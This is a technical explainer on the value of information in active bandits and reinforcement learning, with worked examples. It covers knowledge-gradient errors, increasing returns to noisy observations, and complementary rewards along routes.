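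- "Greedy VOI" compares the agent as it is now with the same agent after it learns this one reward.
- "Omniscient VOI" compares an agent that knows every reward except this one with an agent that knows them all.

Greedy VOI is the value of learning a reward before any others, and Omniscient VOI is the value of learning it after all the others. In a bandit with two untested arms, both with Beta(1,1) beliefs, an agent that knows neither arm's true rate expects 0.5 per round. Learning the first arm's rate would raise this to 0.625, so Greedy VOI is 0.125. If the agent already knew the second arm's rate, learning the first arm's rate would raise its expected reward from 0.625 to 0.667, so Omniscient VOI is 0.042. Krueger and colleagues call their first estimate greedy because it leaves out the possibility of gathering more information afterwards.

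Both rules avoid the false zero in the 0.7 case. They agree there because the safe arm's reward is already known, and each gives the value of perfect information, 0.045 per round. Each query returns only a noisy sample, so both rules overstate the value of a limited number of queries. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they used the value of perfect information and planned to replace it with the value of a finite sample.

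The overestimate matters because of how they turned it into a number of queries. For each state and action, the agent's allowance is

N = k × (episodes remaining) × VOI / c,

where k sets how eager the agent is to query. If k is 1, the total fee, cN, equals the value of perfect information over all remaining episodes. The agent is thus allowed to spend on fees everything that the information could possibly be worth. Treating each bandit round as an episode, the formula gives 45 queries in the 0.7 case. An agent that committed to all 45 would end up about 13 worse off than one that never queried, because it would also lose reward during the tests. Krueger and colleagues used k = 1 in their experiments and suggested that a smaller value might work better.

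### The knowledge gradient can pick the wrong arm

The lower bound shows that some observation is worth paying for, but not which one is best. For example, with beliefs Beta(1,3) and Beta(1,4) about two arms, the knowledge gradient is zero for the first arm and 1/60 for the second, so the rule selects the second arm even though its mean is lower and the agent already knows more about it.

An agent makes this mistake only if it gives future rewards enough weight. In an ordinary bandit, the first arm's score is its mean, 0.25, and the second arm's score is 0.2 plus 1/60 of the horizon multiplier. The second score is higher when the multiplier is above 3. With endless discounted rewards, the multiplier is γ/(1 − γ), so the agent makes the mistake when γ > 0.75. The threshold is lower when successes are rarer. With Beta(1,9) and Beta(1,10), it is 0.6.

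The next table shows why the second arm is a poor choice in an active bandit too. It gives the expected gain per later round if the agent observes only one of the two arms.

| Number of observations | First arm, Beta(1,3) | Second arm, Beta(1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Perfect information | 0.052 | 0.047 |

The second arm is better for one observation and very slightly better for two, but worse for three. Each test of the second arm also loses 0.05 more reward. With 1,000 rounds and a fee of 1, three observations of the first arm have a net value of about 25.5, compared with 18.2 for three of the second.

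A related error makes the agent leave an arm just after it succeeds. In an ordinary bandit, an arm that is optimal to play remains optimal after a success. Edwards and colleagues prove that the knowledge gradient can violate this property. For example, with beliefs of Beta(1,2) and Beta(1,3) about two arms and a discount factor above 5/6, the agent first plays the second arm, which is dominated. If it succeeds, that arm's mean rises to 0.4, the higher of the two. One more failure would only bring it level with the first arm, so the knowledge gradient assigns zero value to observing it again. A success on the first arm would put that arm ahead, so the agent switches to it.

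Edwards and colleagues tested three repairs. The simplest forbids dominated choices. Another values a leading arm by how far a success could raise it instead of how far a failure could lower it. With Beta(1,3) and Beta(1,4), this values the first arm at 0.025 and the second at 0.017. The third, the KG-index, scores each arm separately by the charge per play at which the agent would be indifferent between playing the arm and leaving it alone, if it could learn from only one result. At a discount factor of 0.9, the charges are 0.354 for the first arm and 0.286 for the second, so the agent picks the first. Edwards and colleagues prove that the KG-index never selects a dominated arm.

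None of these repairs makes the agent count more than one observation. In the 0.7 case, the second arm's KG-index over 1,000 rounds is 0.666, just below the 2/3 that a single success could bring. The safe arm yields 0.7, so an agent that uses the index still never tries the second arm.

### Why the losses look small when rewards are free

Edwards and colleagues measured how much reward the agent loses to these errors in ordinary bandits, where it sees every reward. They compared each rule with the Gittins index policy, which is optimal for endless discounted bandits with independent arms. This policy scores each arm using only information about that arm, then plays the arm with the highest score. They calculated the results exactly for two arms with success-or-failure rewards and used simulations for the other experiments, with 160,000 runs for most problems. They drew the true reward rates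 from the agent's prior, so its initial beliefs were correct on average.

With two Beta(1,1) arms and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99, a greedy agent that always played the arm with the highest mean lost only 0.64% to 1.77% of the optimal reward. The knowledge gradient lost less. Thompson sampling lost 1.3% to 4%, because it kept making random choices after they stopped being useful. At lower discount factors, dominated choices caused much of the knowledge gradient's loss. At higher ones, most of its loss came from exploring too little, which forbidding dominated choices didn't correct. The KG-index did well at lower discount factors but worse at higher ones.

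With Gaussian rewards, the knowledge gradient and the KG-index did best when each observation was precise. They were weakest at intermediate noise levels, where looking several steps ahead mattered most. When observations were extremely noisy, learning took so long that a simple greedy policy was again effective.

The greedy agent in these tests learned from every play, even when the value of information was zero, because it never had to decide whether learning was worthwhile. If it chose a bad arm, it saw the failures, lowered its estimate and usually moved on. The losses of under 2% may therefore not mean that short-sighted rules are good enough when an agent has to decide whether to observe rewards.

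In an active bandit, an agent that values an observation at zero doesn't query the reward, so its beliefs never change. With the same two arms and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never observed a reward would earn an average of 0.5 per round. Observing one reward and then choosing an arm permanently would raise this to 0.5825, and the optimal policy earns at least that much. An agent that never observes rewards therefore loses at least 14%, compared with at most 1.77% for the greedy agent that observes every reward.

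The comparison also explains how the knowledge gradient could do worse than a greedy policy when all arms had low success rates. Edwards and colleagues describe the knowledge gradient as a single improvement on a policy that picks the arm with the highest prior mean and keeps playing it. An agent that makes this improvement can expect to do at least as well as that policy. It has no such guarantee against a greedy agent that sees free rewards, because that agent reconsiders its choice as rewards arrive. The guarantee is more useful in an active bandit, where an agent that doesn't query cannot reconsider.

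Offline problems with a fixed number of measurements also hide the error. Wang and Powell report that, for Gaussian rewards and only two alternatives, the knowledge gradient is optimal for any measurement budget. The experimenter must use the whole budget, so the rule only has to choose which alternative to measure next. A rule that is optimal for that choice can still be wrong about whether a measurement is worth making.

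With more alternatives, the knowledge gradient is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result if an extra observation never becomes more valuable as the experimenter learns more. But Wang and Powell prove that this condition can fail for any independent Gaussian prior with noisy measurements.

### Looking several steps ahead, but not far enough

An agent can also err the other way, counting several observations but too few later decisions. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies this case. Its examples include people who each try a few prompts on an AI system and share the results. Each person sees the full history, makes m decisions and leaves. They plan optimally across those decisions and may explore, but don't count the benefit to anyone who comes later. Everyone sees rewards without penalty, but playing an arm carries a small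 penalty.

For any fixed m of at least 2, if the cost of playing is small enough and only the total number of good and bad results matters, people have a positive probability of permanently abandoning the better arm, so their total regret grows in proportion to time. In the proof, the better arm starts with a lower expected reward and then fails repeatedly, until even m − 1 successes in a row would leave its expected reward below the other arm's. After that, nobody starts with it, because m decisions are too few for one person to both discover that it is better and benefit from the discovery. If this arm starts at Beta(1,1), people can abandon it after at most m plays of it.

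This result is compatible with the small losses that Edwards and colleagues measured. Regret that grows in proportion to time means the average loss per round never disappears, but that loss can be small. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the future about the weight of 99 rounds, so a small loss per round adds up to little. The paper's lower bound on the probability of failure falls exponentially as m increases, but how fast the actual probability falls is an open question.

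## Why is the first noisy observation worth so little?

If rewards are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve with no upper or lower limit, one observation is always worth something. But if the rewards are noisy, its value can be so small that an agent following a one-step rule acts just as it would if the value were zero.

### The Gaussian formula

Suppose an agent knows the mean reward of a safe arm and expects a second arm's mean to be lower by d. The agent's belief about the second arm's mean is Gaussian with variance σ². Rewards from that arm vary around its true mean with noise variance λ.

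After m observations, the variance of the agent's belief falls from σ² to 1/(1/σ² + m/λ). The agent can't know in advance where its estimate will end up, but it does know how far the estimate is likely to move. The change will be Gaussian, with mean zero and a variance equal to the fall in the belief's variance:

s² = σ² − 1/(1/σ² + m/λ) = σ² × m/(m + λ/σ²).

The agent switches arms only if its estimate rises by more than d, and it then gains the excess. Write the change as sZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, variance 1). The average of sZ, counting only the cases where it exceeds d, is s·φ(d/s). From this we subtract d times the probability of those cases, which is Φ(−d/s). Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The batch value is therefore

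v(m) = s·f(−d/s), where f(z) = z·Φ(z) + φ(z).

With m = 1, this is the knowledge gradient. In *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) use the same formula to value a batch, treating m observations as one that is m times as precise. The formula gives the same answer whether the unknown arm is behind or ahead by d, because the bell curve is symmetric.

### A hundred observations and one

If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 100, a single reward moves the agent's estimate by only 1/101 of the difference between that reward and what the agent expected. To close a gap of d = 0.5, the reward would have to be 50.5 higher than expected, which is about five standard deviations. The chance of that is about 1 in 4 million.

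The table uses 10,000 rounds and a fee of 1 per observation. For each observation, the agent also gives up an expected 0.5 by playing the second arm, so it gives up 1.5 in total.

| Observations, m | Chance that the agent switches | v(m), per later decision | Net gain over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000025% | 0.0000000047 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.018% | 0.0000062 | −2.9 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.00082 | 0.7 |
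| 10 | 4.9% | 0.0061 | 46 |
| 20 | 11% | 0.022 | 187 |
| 50 | 19% | 0.062 | 539 |
| 100 | 24% | 0.100 | 838 |
| 250 | 28% | 0.145 | 1,034 |
| 500 | 29% | 0.167 | 841 |

One observation is worth about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per later decision, so it would take more than 300 million later decisions to make up for the 1.5 lost by querying. A hundred observations are worth about 0.10 per later decision, roughly half the 0.198 that perfect information is worth. An agent that uses the online knowledge gradient multiplies the value of one observation by 9,999, gets about 0.00005 and refuses to query. It would refuse even if there were no fee, because it would still give up 0.5 by playing the second arm.

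An agent that estimates the value by simulation would also have to simulate about 4 million single results, on average, to find one that changes its choice. With a few thousand simulations, it would almost certainly estimate the value as exactly zero.

The curve of v(m) against m is S-shaped. It is almost flat for the first few observations, then rises quickly and levels off towards 0.198. It is steepest around the 18th observation, which adds about 0.0016 per later decision, roughly 350,000 times as much as the first.

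### Noise matters because of the gap

Powell, in *The Knowledge Gradient*, a retrospective on his group's research, says that this failure of diminishing returns happens whenever experiments are very noisy, but the gap between the arms' means matters too. With a noise variance of 100, one observation is worth 0.040 per later decision if the means are equal, 0.008 if they differ by 0.1, 0.0002 if they differ by 0.25, and 5 × 10⁻⁹ if they differ by 0.5. With equal means, there is no S-curve. The first observation is the most valuable, and a hundred are worth only about seven times as much as one.

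Differentiating v(m) twice shows where the curve is steepest. Let k be the noise variance divided by the prior variance, and g the squared gap divided by the prior variance. The steepest point is at

m = (k/8) × (g − 1 + √(g² + 14g + 1)).

With k = 100 and g = 0.25, this is about 17.3. The curve is steepest at zero observations only if the gap is zero. Otherwise, the steepest point moves out in proportion to the noise. So for any positive gap, the curve is S-shaped and starts flat. If the noise is low, though, the agent gets past the flat part with its first observation or two.

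Powell and Ryzhov compare two cases that both have a gap of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 1.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. They describe the first curve as concave, meaning that each observation adds less than the one before, and the second as an S-curve. By the formula above, the curves are steepest at about 1.5 and 9.3 observations, respectively. Even the first curve is not quite concave, because the second observation adds more (about 0.000029) than the first (about 0.000009). Powell and Ryzhov's plot starts at one observation, so it leaves out the flat part.

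### The economics of a little information

The economists Radner and Stiglitz (1984) proved a general version of this result in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. They considered a decision-maker who can choose how much information to get, and showed that, under conditions that look mild, the marginal value of information is zero when the decision-maker has none. Free information never lowers the expected payoff, so its marginal value must rise somewhere unless information is worthless in any amount.

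The doctor in the earlier example puts the probability of disease at 0.6 and treats above 0.25 (a harm of 1 against a benefit of 3). Now the doctor can order a test that is right with probability q for sick and healthy patients alike. At q = 0.5 the result carries no information. A negative result brings the probability of disease below 0.25 only if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. Below that accuracy the doctor treats whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Above it, the test is worth 2.2q − 1.8, which is 0.18 for a 90% accurate test and 0.4 for a perfect one.

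*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that a weak signal moves a decision-maker's beliefs too little to change what they do, unless they start out exactly indifferent between two options.

The theorem also covers decisions that can change by small amounts, such as setting a price. With no information, the decision-maker takes the same action whatever signal arrives. A slightly informative signal then changes two things:

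- Some signals become more likely in some situations than in others. This has no effect on the payoff by itself, because the decision-maker still takes the same action after all of them.
- The decision-maker can adjust the action slightly after each signal. But the original action was already the best one on average, so a small adjustment brings a gain that is much smaller still.

Neither change adds anything in proportion to the amount of information, so the marginal value is zero.

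### When the theorem fails

Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible situations and signals. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends their theorem to infinite numbers of both and uses examples to show why its two kinds of conditions matter.

The first condition is that the best action must not jump when beliefs change slightly. This fails if two options are equally good at the start, because even a weak signal then breaks the tie. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, the decision-maker is indifferent at the start, and the value of information rises in a straight line from zero. The first observation is valuable for the same reason in a bandit whose two arms have equal means.

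The second condition is that information must not arrive too quickly. Suppose an inspector checks a machine part for cracks with a method that never gives a false alarm but finds a real crack only 1% of the time. The inspector will nearly always find nothing, but if a crack does turn up, the right action is clear. Doubling the detection rate to 2% doubles the number of useful detections, so the value of the information is proportional to its amount even when that amount is small. Chade and Schlee give a similar example, in which one signal is rare but reveals the truth with certainty.

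Chade and Schlee prove that measuring information in different units can't remove the flat start if the first small amount of information has a positive marginal cost. In the Gaussian example, the net gain is −1.5 after one observation, −2.9 after two, −3.7 after three and −2.6 after four, and it becomes positive at five. Plotting it against hours or pounds instead of observations would stretch or squeeze the horizontal axis but wouldn't remove the dip.

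Because of the dip, a small change in the fee can make the best number of observations jump. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 rounds, no fixed batch is worth buying if the fee is above about 12. Just below that fee, the best batch has nearly 40 observations. A batch of only two or three is never the best choice, whatever the fee.

The theorem does not strictly cover this example. Chade and Schlee point out that counting Gaussian observations violates the condition on how quickly information arrives, because s grows with the square root of m and so has infinite slope at m = 0. Several economic models avoid the flat start in this way. But the theorem's conditions are sufficient, not necessary. When the choice is between two arms with a positive gap, the chance of crossing the gap shrinks so fast as m approaches zero that the marginal value there is still zero.

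Gaussian observations don't guarantee diminishing returns in other decisions either. Chade and Schlee construct a problem with an unbounded payoff in which every observation is worth more than the one before it. They conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

### Too many alternatives

Increasing returns also explain why, as Frazier and Powell found, it can be better to ignore some identical alternatives. How many to ignore depends on the noise, as Powell and Ryzhov show with 50 alternatives and 50 measurements. It is best to measure every alternative once when there is little noise (λ = 1/2), but to pick eight at random and divide the measurements among them when there is much more (λ = 16).

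The difference follows from the Gaussian formula. If an experimenter measures several alternatives equally often and picks the one with the highest estimate, the expected gain is s times the expected maximum of that many standard Gaussian draws. That maximum is about 2.25 for 50 draws and 1.42 for eight. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 16, measuring all 50 alternatives once gives s = 0.24 and a gain of about 0.55. Dividing the same 50 measurements among eight alternatives, an average of 6.25 each, gives s = 0.53 and a gain of about 0.75. The experimenter chooses from fewer alternatives but can tell much more reliably which of them is best.

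The alternatives all start with equal means, so the first measurement has no gap to overcome. But each alternative that does well in testing raises the standard for the next, so one noisy measurement of the fiftieth alternative is unlikely to change the choice.

Frazier and Powell also showed that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each alternative has been measured enough times. A one-step rule can therefore become a better guide later in the process, but an agent that is penalized for each observation may never get that far.

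### Can a better measure of information remove the problem?

Radner and Stiglitz recognised that their result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that a natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere. He measures information by how far it moves the decision-maker's beliefs on average, which one can express in bits. He assumes that, for each quantity of information, the decision-maker gets the most useful experiment of that size.

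In the doctor's example, a test with 82% accuracy provides about 0.30 bits of information per patient and is worth nothing, while a perfect test provides 0.97 bits and is worth 0.4. Giving the perfect test to a random 31% of patients also provides an average of 0.30 bits per patient, but in a more useful form, worth 0.125.

Whitmeyer's proof relies on mixing experiments at random. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, each the best available for its quantity of information. The mixture uses no more than the average of the two quantities, and its value is the average of the two experiments' values. The best experiment for that average quantity must be at least as valuable, so the value curve never lies below a straight line between two of its points. A curve that starts flat and then rises would break this rule, so the first small amount of information has positive marginal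 value in any problem where information could matter.

This is consistent with Chade and Schlee's proof that changing the units cannot remove the dip. They relabelled the same series of experiments, whereas Whitmeyer lets the decision-maker choose a different kind of experiment. The mixtures are also close to the exception Chade and Schlee identified, because a small amount of information can be a small chance of learning something decisive.

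An agent in an active bandit doesn't have this freedom. It gives up c to observe one whole reward, with whatever noise the arm produces, and can't exchange that observation for a 1% chance of a precise measurement. In the Gaussian example, one observation provides about 1.4% as many bits of information as a hundred observations, but only about one twenty-millionth of their value.

The agent can randomise over how many observations to buy. A 1% chance of buying 100 observations means buying one on average, and it is worth about 0.001 per later decision, some 200,000 times as much as buying one for certain. But the agent has to value the batch of 100 to find this out, and an agent using a one-step rule never does. An agent that has valued the batch doesn't need to randomise. If the batch has a net gain of 838, a 1% chance of buying it has an expected net gain of 8.38, so the agent should buy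 the batch outright.

Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the decision-maker gets the least useful experiment of each size. If the number of possible situations and useful actions is finite, small amounts of information are then worth exactly zero from almost any starting belief. Diminishing returns therefore depend on whether the decision-maker can choose the form of the information as well as the amount.

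### Comparing one observation with two

An agent can check for increasing returns without plotting the whole curve. Reyes and Powell suggest computing the knowledge gradient for one observation and then for two, which takes one extra use of the formula. If the value more than doubles, so that v(2) is greater than 2v(1), the second observation adds more than the first, and the one-step value is a poor guide. Reyes and Powell write that the value follows an S-curve if the knowledge gradient "increases" between the two. Read literally, that would be true of every Gaussian arm the agent is unsure about, because two observations are always worth more than one. Reading "increases" as "more than doubles" also fits their proposed remedy, which is to score each arm by its highest average value per observation.

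In the Gaussian example, the second observation multiplies the value by about 1,300, a clear warning that a one-step rule may misjudge when to query. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 100, one observation would be worth 0.100 and two would be worth 0.135, so there would be no such warning.

For a single Gaussian arm, the value that each additional observation adds rises to one peak and then falls. If the second observation adds no more than the first, no later one does either, so a batch of m observations is worth at most m times as much as one. In that case, if one observation is worth less than its query cost, so is any fixed batch, although a plan that adapts to each result might be worth its cost.

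The test is less reliable for success-or-failure rewards. Powell and Ryzhov write that such rewards always produce an S-curve, but the clinic's problem is an exception when the established treatment works 60% of the time. The first observation then adds 0.033 per later patient, and the second adds only 0.017. When the established treatment works 70% of the time, the test's warning is correct, because the first observation adds nothing and the second adds 0.017.

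But the test can also miss a problem. With a Beta(2,2) belief about the new treatment and an established one that works 70% of the time, one observation and two observations are both worth zero, so the value does not more than double. Yet a batch of seven is worth buying over 1,000 rounds at a fee of 1. If both values are zero, the agent needs to check larger batches before deciding not to buy.

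## What changes when a decision depends on several rewards along a path?

Noise can make a single observation nearly worthless, but an observation can also be worth nothing even when it reveals a reward exactly. This happens in environments with states, where an agent often has to choose between whole routes. A route's value is the sum of the rewards along it, so learning one reward may not change which route the agent chooses.

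### Two rewards on one route

Suppose an agent makes the same short journey 100 times, choosing one of two routes at the start of each trip, or episode. The known route always gives a total reward of 1.6. The untried route has two steps, each with a fixed reward of either 0 or 1. The agent thinks the two values are equally likely at each step and that the two rewards are independent. Observing a step's reward costs c = 1, and the agent never needs to do so more than once per step because the reward doesn't change.

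The agent expects a total reward of 1 from the untried route, so it takes the known one. If it saw that one of the steps gave a reward of 1, it would expect 1.5 from the untried route, which is still less than the known route's 1.6. One observation is therefore worth zero, however many episodes remain. But if the agent saw both rewards, there would be a 1/4 chance that both were 1. It would then switch and gain an extra 0.4 per later episode, so the two observations together are worth 0.1 per later episode.

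The best plan is to take the untried route once, query the first reward, and query the second only if the first is 1. The agent gives up an expected 0.6 by taking this route, and its query fees average 1.5. It expects to gain 9.9 over the 99 later episodes, for a net gain of 7.8. Querying both rewards whatever the first one is would net 7.3.

An agent using a one-step rule never tries the route, because it would give up 1.6 for an observation it values at zero. But if it had already seen a first reward of 1, it would value the next observation at 0.2 per later episode, or 19.8 in total, and would query because this exceeds the fee of 1.

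The plan assumes, as Krueger and colleagues do in active reinforcement learning, that the agent sees a reward as soon as it queries it. They point out that this may require keeping a person on call, which is itself expensive. If results arrived only at the end of an episode, the agent would do best to query one reward, then query the other in a later episode if the first was 1. The net gain would fall only slightly, to 7.65.

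Wang and Powell note that when an experimenter measures one alternative repeatedly, sufficiently precise measurements restore diminishing returns. More precision would not help here, because each measurement is already perfect but covers only half of the route.

Looking two observations ahead isn't enough either. Suppose the untried route has three such steps and the known route yields 2.6. Two rewards of 1 would raise the expected total only to 2.5, so one or two observations alone are worth nothing. All three together are worth 0.05 per later episode. An agent that stops querying at the first 0 would still net about 2.1 over 100 episodes.

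### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, apply the same idea to observations. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is worth less once she has the other. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses) tend to be complements, because neither predicts rain well by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close.

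The same two observations can be substitutes in one decision and complements in another. The table shows this for the two-step route by changing only the known route's reward. It also shows how that change affects the two estimates that Krueger and colleagues tried: Greedy VOI, which values a reward as if the agent learned it before all the others, and Omniscient VOI, which values it as if the agent learned it after all the others.

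| Known route pays | One reward, learned first (Greedy VOI) | One reward, learned last (Omniscient VOI) | Both rewards together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rewards along the path are substitutes when the known route's reward is between 1 and 4/3, and complements when it is between 4/3 and 2. In the bandit with a safe arm of reward 0.7, neither Greedy VOI nor Omniscient VOI wrongly gave a value of zero, but on a path either can. If the known route's reward is 1.6, an agent using Greedy VOI would make no queries. An agent using Omniscient VOI would make none when that reward is 1.0, although a single observation is worth 0.25 per later episode.

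*The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) reports that the values of separate pieces of information add up only under certain conditions. In *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, Keisler (2005) derives conditions under which learning two independent quantities is worth more than the combined value of learning each alone. He studies a choice between two options with Gaussian beliefs, which closely matches a choice between two routes.

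The Gaussian formula for the batch value gives a sense of when this happens. Suppose a route has two independent rewards, the agent is equally unsure about each, and the route's expected total is d below that of the known route. Observing both rewards is worth less than the sum of the two observations' separate values when d is zero, but more once d exceeds about 0.72 standard deviations of the agent's belief about one reward. So complementarity doesn't require rewards with upper limits, though without limits a single observation always has some value.

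### Why greedy selection loses its guarantee

Diminishing returns across a set of observations are called submodularity. A measure of value is submodular if adding an observation to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. The knowledge gradient's 63% guarantee relies on this condition. Under the same condition, the guarantee extends to any greedy procedure that keeps adding the most useful observation, provided extra observations never reduce the value.

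Krause and Guestrin prove that the value of information is not submodular. In their example, an item is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a program chooses whether to label it and which label to give. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and leaving the item unlabelled earns 0. The program can look at two independent clues, each right 75% of the time.

With one clue, the expected reward for labelling the item is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, no better than leaving it alone, so the clue is worth nothing. With both clues, the program labels the item only if they agree. Both clues are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so together they are worth 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 0.375.

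The first clue does provide more information about the correct label (about 0.19 bits) than the second adds (about 0.14 bits). *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain is submodular when observations are independent given the thing they measure, as they are here. The greedy guarantee therefore applies to an agent that wants to learn as much as possible, but not to one that wants to make the best decision.

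Without submodularity, a greedy choice can be almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose the agent with the two-step route can make only two observations, and observing a third reward elsewhere is worth 0.001 per later episode by itself. Greedy selection observes the third reward first, because observing either reward on the route alone is worth zero. Its one remaining observation can't change the choice of route, so the agent gains 0.001 per episode when it could have gained 0.1 by observing both rewards on the route.

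Letting the agent choose each observation after seeing the previous result does not fix this problem. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends several guarantees for greedy algorithms to sequential choices, but only for problems where an observation's expected benefit never rises as results come in. The two-step route does not meet this condition, because observing a first reward of 1 raises the expected benefit of the next observation from zero to 0.2.

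Complementary observations are also hard for any other general method to choose well. Chen and Waggoner study algorithms that can look up the value of any set of observations but have no other information about the problem. Such an algorithm can reach the 63% guarantee in a reasonable time if the observations are substitutes. If they are complements, no such algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value without looking up the values of exponentially many sets.

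Suppose there are 100 sensors, each showing 0 or 1 at random, and the right decision depends on whether a particular group of 50 shows an odd or even number of 1s. Reading any set of sensors that omits even one of those 50 has no value, so an algorithm can't tell when it is close to the right set. An agent choosing between routes usually has an easier problem, because if it knows the map, it knows which rewards add up on the same route.

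### What a zero does tell the agent

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that in decisions with a finite number of options, an observation with zero value can't make any other observation less valuable. The value of two observations together is the value of the first plus the average value of the second once the agent has seen the first. If the first is worth nothing, the average value of the second after it equals the value of both together. Extra information never lowers the expected result, so the value of both is at least the value of the second alone.

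In one example, an observation that could not change the decision raises the average value of another observation from 0.068 to 0.085. It makes one of three possibilities less likely, leaving mainly the two that the other observation can tell apart. In a different example, two observations help with the same choice, and having one cuts the value of the other from 2.5 to 0.094. The first observation can reduce the value of the second in this way only if at least one of its results would change the decision.

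The theorem guarantees that an observation that is worthless on its own won't reduce the value of later ones, but not that it will increase their value. The agent still incurs a penalty for making it, and some observations are worthless in any combination with others.

Complementary observations can also lead people to study the wrong things when they can make an observation every time. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) models a community whose members each choose one source of information about an unknown quantity and pass on their results. Depending on the sources, the community either learns as fast as possible in the long run or gets stuck on inferior sources. It gets stuck because earlier results affect which source is most useful to the next person, who has no reason to make an observation that would help only others.

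### Rewards that are never worth buying

A value of information of zero can also be correct. Schulze and Evans illustrate the difference between correct and mistaken zeros with two small environments, Late Fork and Early Fork. In both, the agent knows where every action leads but not what reward it gives, and the agent has a choice in only one state.

- **Late Fork:** the agent passes through a fixed series of steps and then chooses between two actions at the end. It should query only at the end.
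- **Early Fork:** the agent chooses at the start and then follows the branch it picked. It may need to query rewards all the way along, because each one contributes to the total for that branch.

In Late Fork, write U for the total reward on the shared steps, and B₁ and B₂ for the rewards of the two final actions. The agent compares U + B₁ with U + B₂. U cancels out, so information about it can't affect the choice. If there are two shared steps, an agent that queries everything spends two-thirds of its fees on rewards that don't matter.

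In Early Fork, no rewards cancel. The two-step route is a small version of Early Fork with one branch already known. A one-step rule may therefore assign zero value to querying a reward in either environment, but that zero is guaranteed to be correct only for the shared steps in Late Fork.

The long-Y is a longer version of Late Fork. The agent travels along a stem before the path divides, and only the two states at the tips are worth querying. Krueger and colleagues, who designed the long-Y, compare the stem to the opening position in chess, which every game passes through exactly once.

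An agent can tell the two kinds of zero apart by checking whether a reward would matter for at least some possible values of the other rewards. On the two-step route, the first reward matters if the second is 1. A reward on the stem of the long-Y never matters, whatever values the other rewards take.

To make this check, the agent must know which steps it can avoid. Since it sees transitions without querying, it can sometimes explore the map first and query rewards later. Krueger and colleagues note that the optimal agent does this in some environments. A rule that scores queries by bits of information would not distinguish avoidable steps from unavoidable ones, because querying an uncertain reward on the stem provides as many bits as querying an equally uncertain one at a tip.

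### An unavoidable reward that is worth buying

The advice to ignore unavoidable rewards assumes that they carry no information about other rewards. Suppose each episode now has three steps:

1. The agent makes a fixed move and receives either +0.1 or −0.1, with equal chance.
2. It makes another fixed move, which earns nothing.
3. It chooses left or right. One side pays 1 and the other pays 0.

A first reward of +0.1 means that going left will be rewarded, and −0.1 means that going right will be. The environment draws the rewarded direction at random in each episode. Seeing a reward carries a penalty of 0.2.

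Without looking, the agent has to guess and earns an average of 0.5 per episode. If it gives up 0.2 to see the first reward, it always picks the correct side and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Over 100 episodes, it earns 80 instead of an average of 50.

An agent that uses the next-decision value never queries a reward. When it receives the first reward, its next move is fixed, so no information can improve that move. Querying the final reward doesn't help either, because the agent has already guessed by then and the next episode has a new answer.

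This mistake is easier to fix than the one on the two-step route. The agent needs only one observation, and it will value that observation correctly, at 0.5, if it accounts for every later decision in the episode. The same calculation works for a less reliable signal: if the first reward pointed to the correct side with probability q, observing it would be worth q − 0.5, so the agent should query it when q is above 0.7.

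Strictly, this environment falls outside Schulze and Evans's definition, in which a reward depends only on the current state and action, because a hidden draw links the first reward to the last. Krueger and colleagues mention that such cases matter in practice because the person giving the rewards may be able to see features that are missing from the agent's description of the situation. A reward can then give the agent information about more than the action it just took.

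### What the 2016 experiments found

Krueger and colleagues compared several query rules in three environments:

- A chain of length 10, with a reward only at the end.
- The long-Y, also of length 10.
- A 4 × 4 grid, with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of either 1 or 10. The agents were given the transitions and the number of episodes. They started with an independent Gaussian prior for each reward, with mean 0 and variance 1.

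All the agents chose their actions by Thompson sampling, drawing a new sample at the start of each episode. They used a separate rule to choose which rewards to query.

| Query rule | How it decided |
|---|---|
| Fixed allowance | Up to 25 queries for each state and action, or the same total shared freely among them |
| Simulated query rollouts | Simulate the remaining episodes with different numbers of queries per state and action, and use the number that does best |
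| Greedy VOI and Omniscient VOI | Estimate the value of each reward separately and set its allowance in proportion |
| No queries | Never pay |

Simulating every visit was slow, so Krueger and colleagues also used an approximate version of the rollouts. It assumes the agent learns the rewards it queries without having to travel to them. The agent could repeat this calculation at the start of every episode and adjust its plan to the time left.

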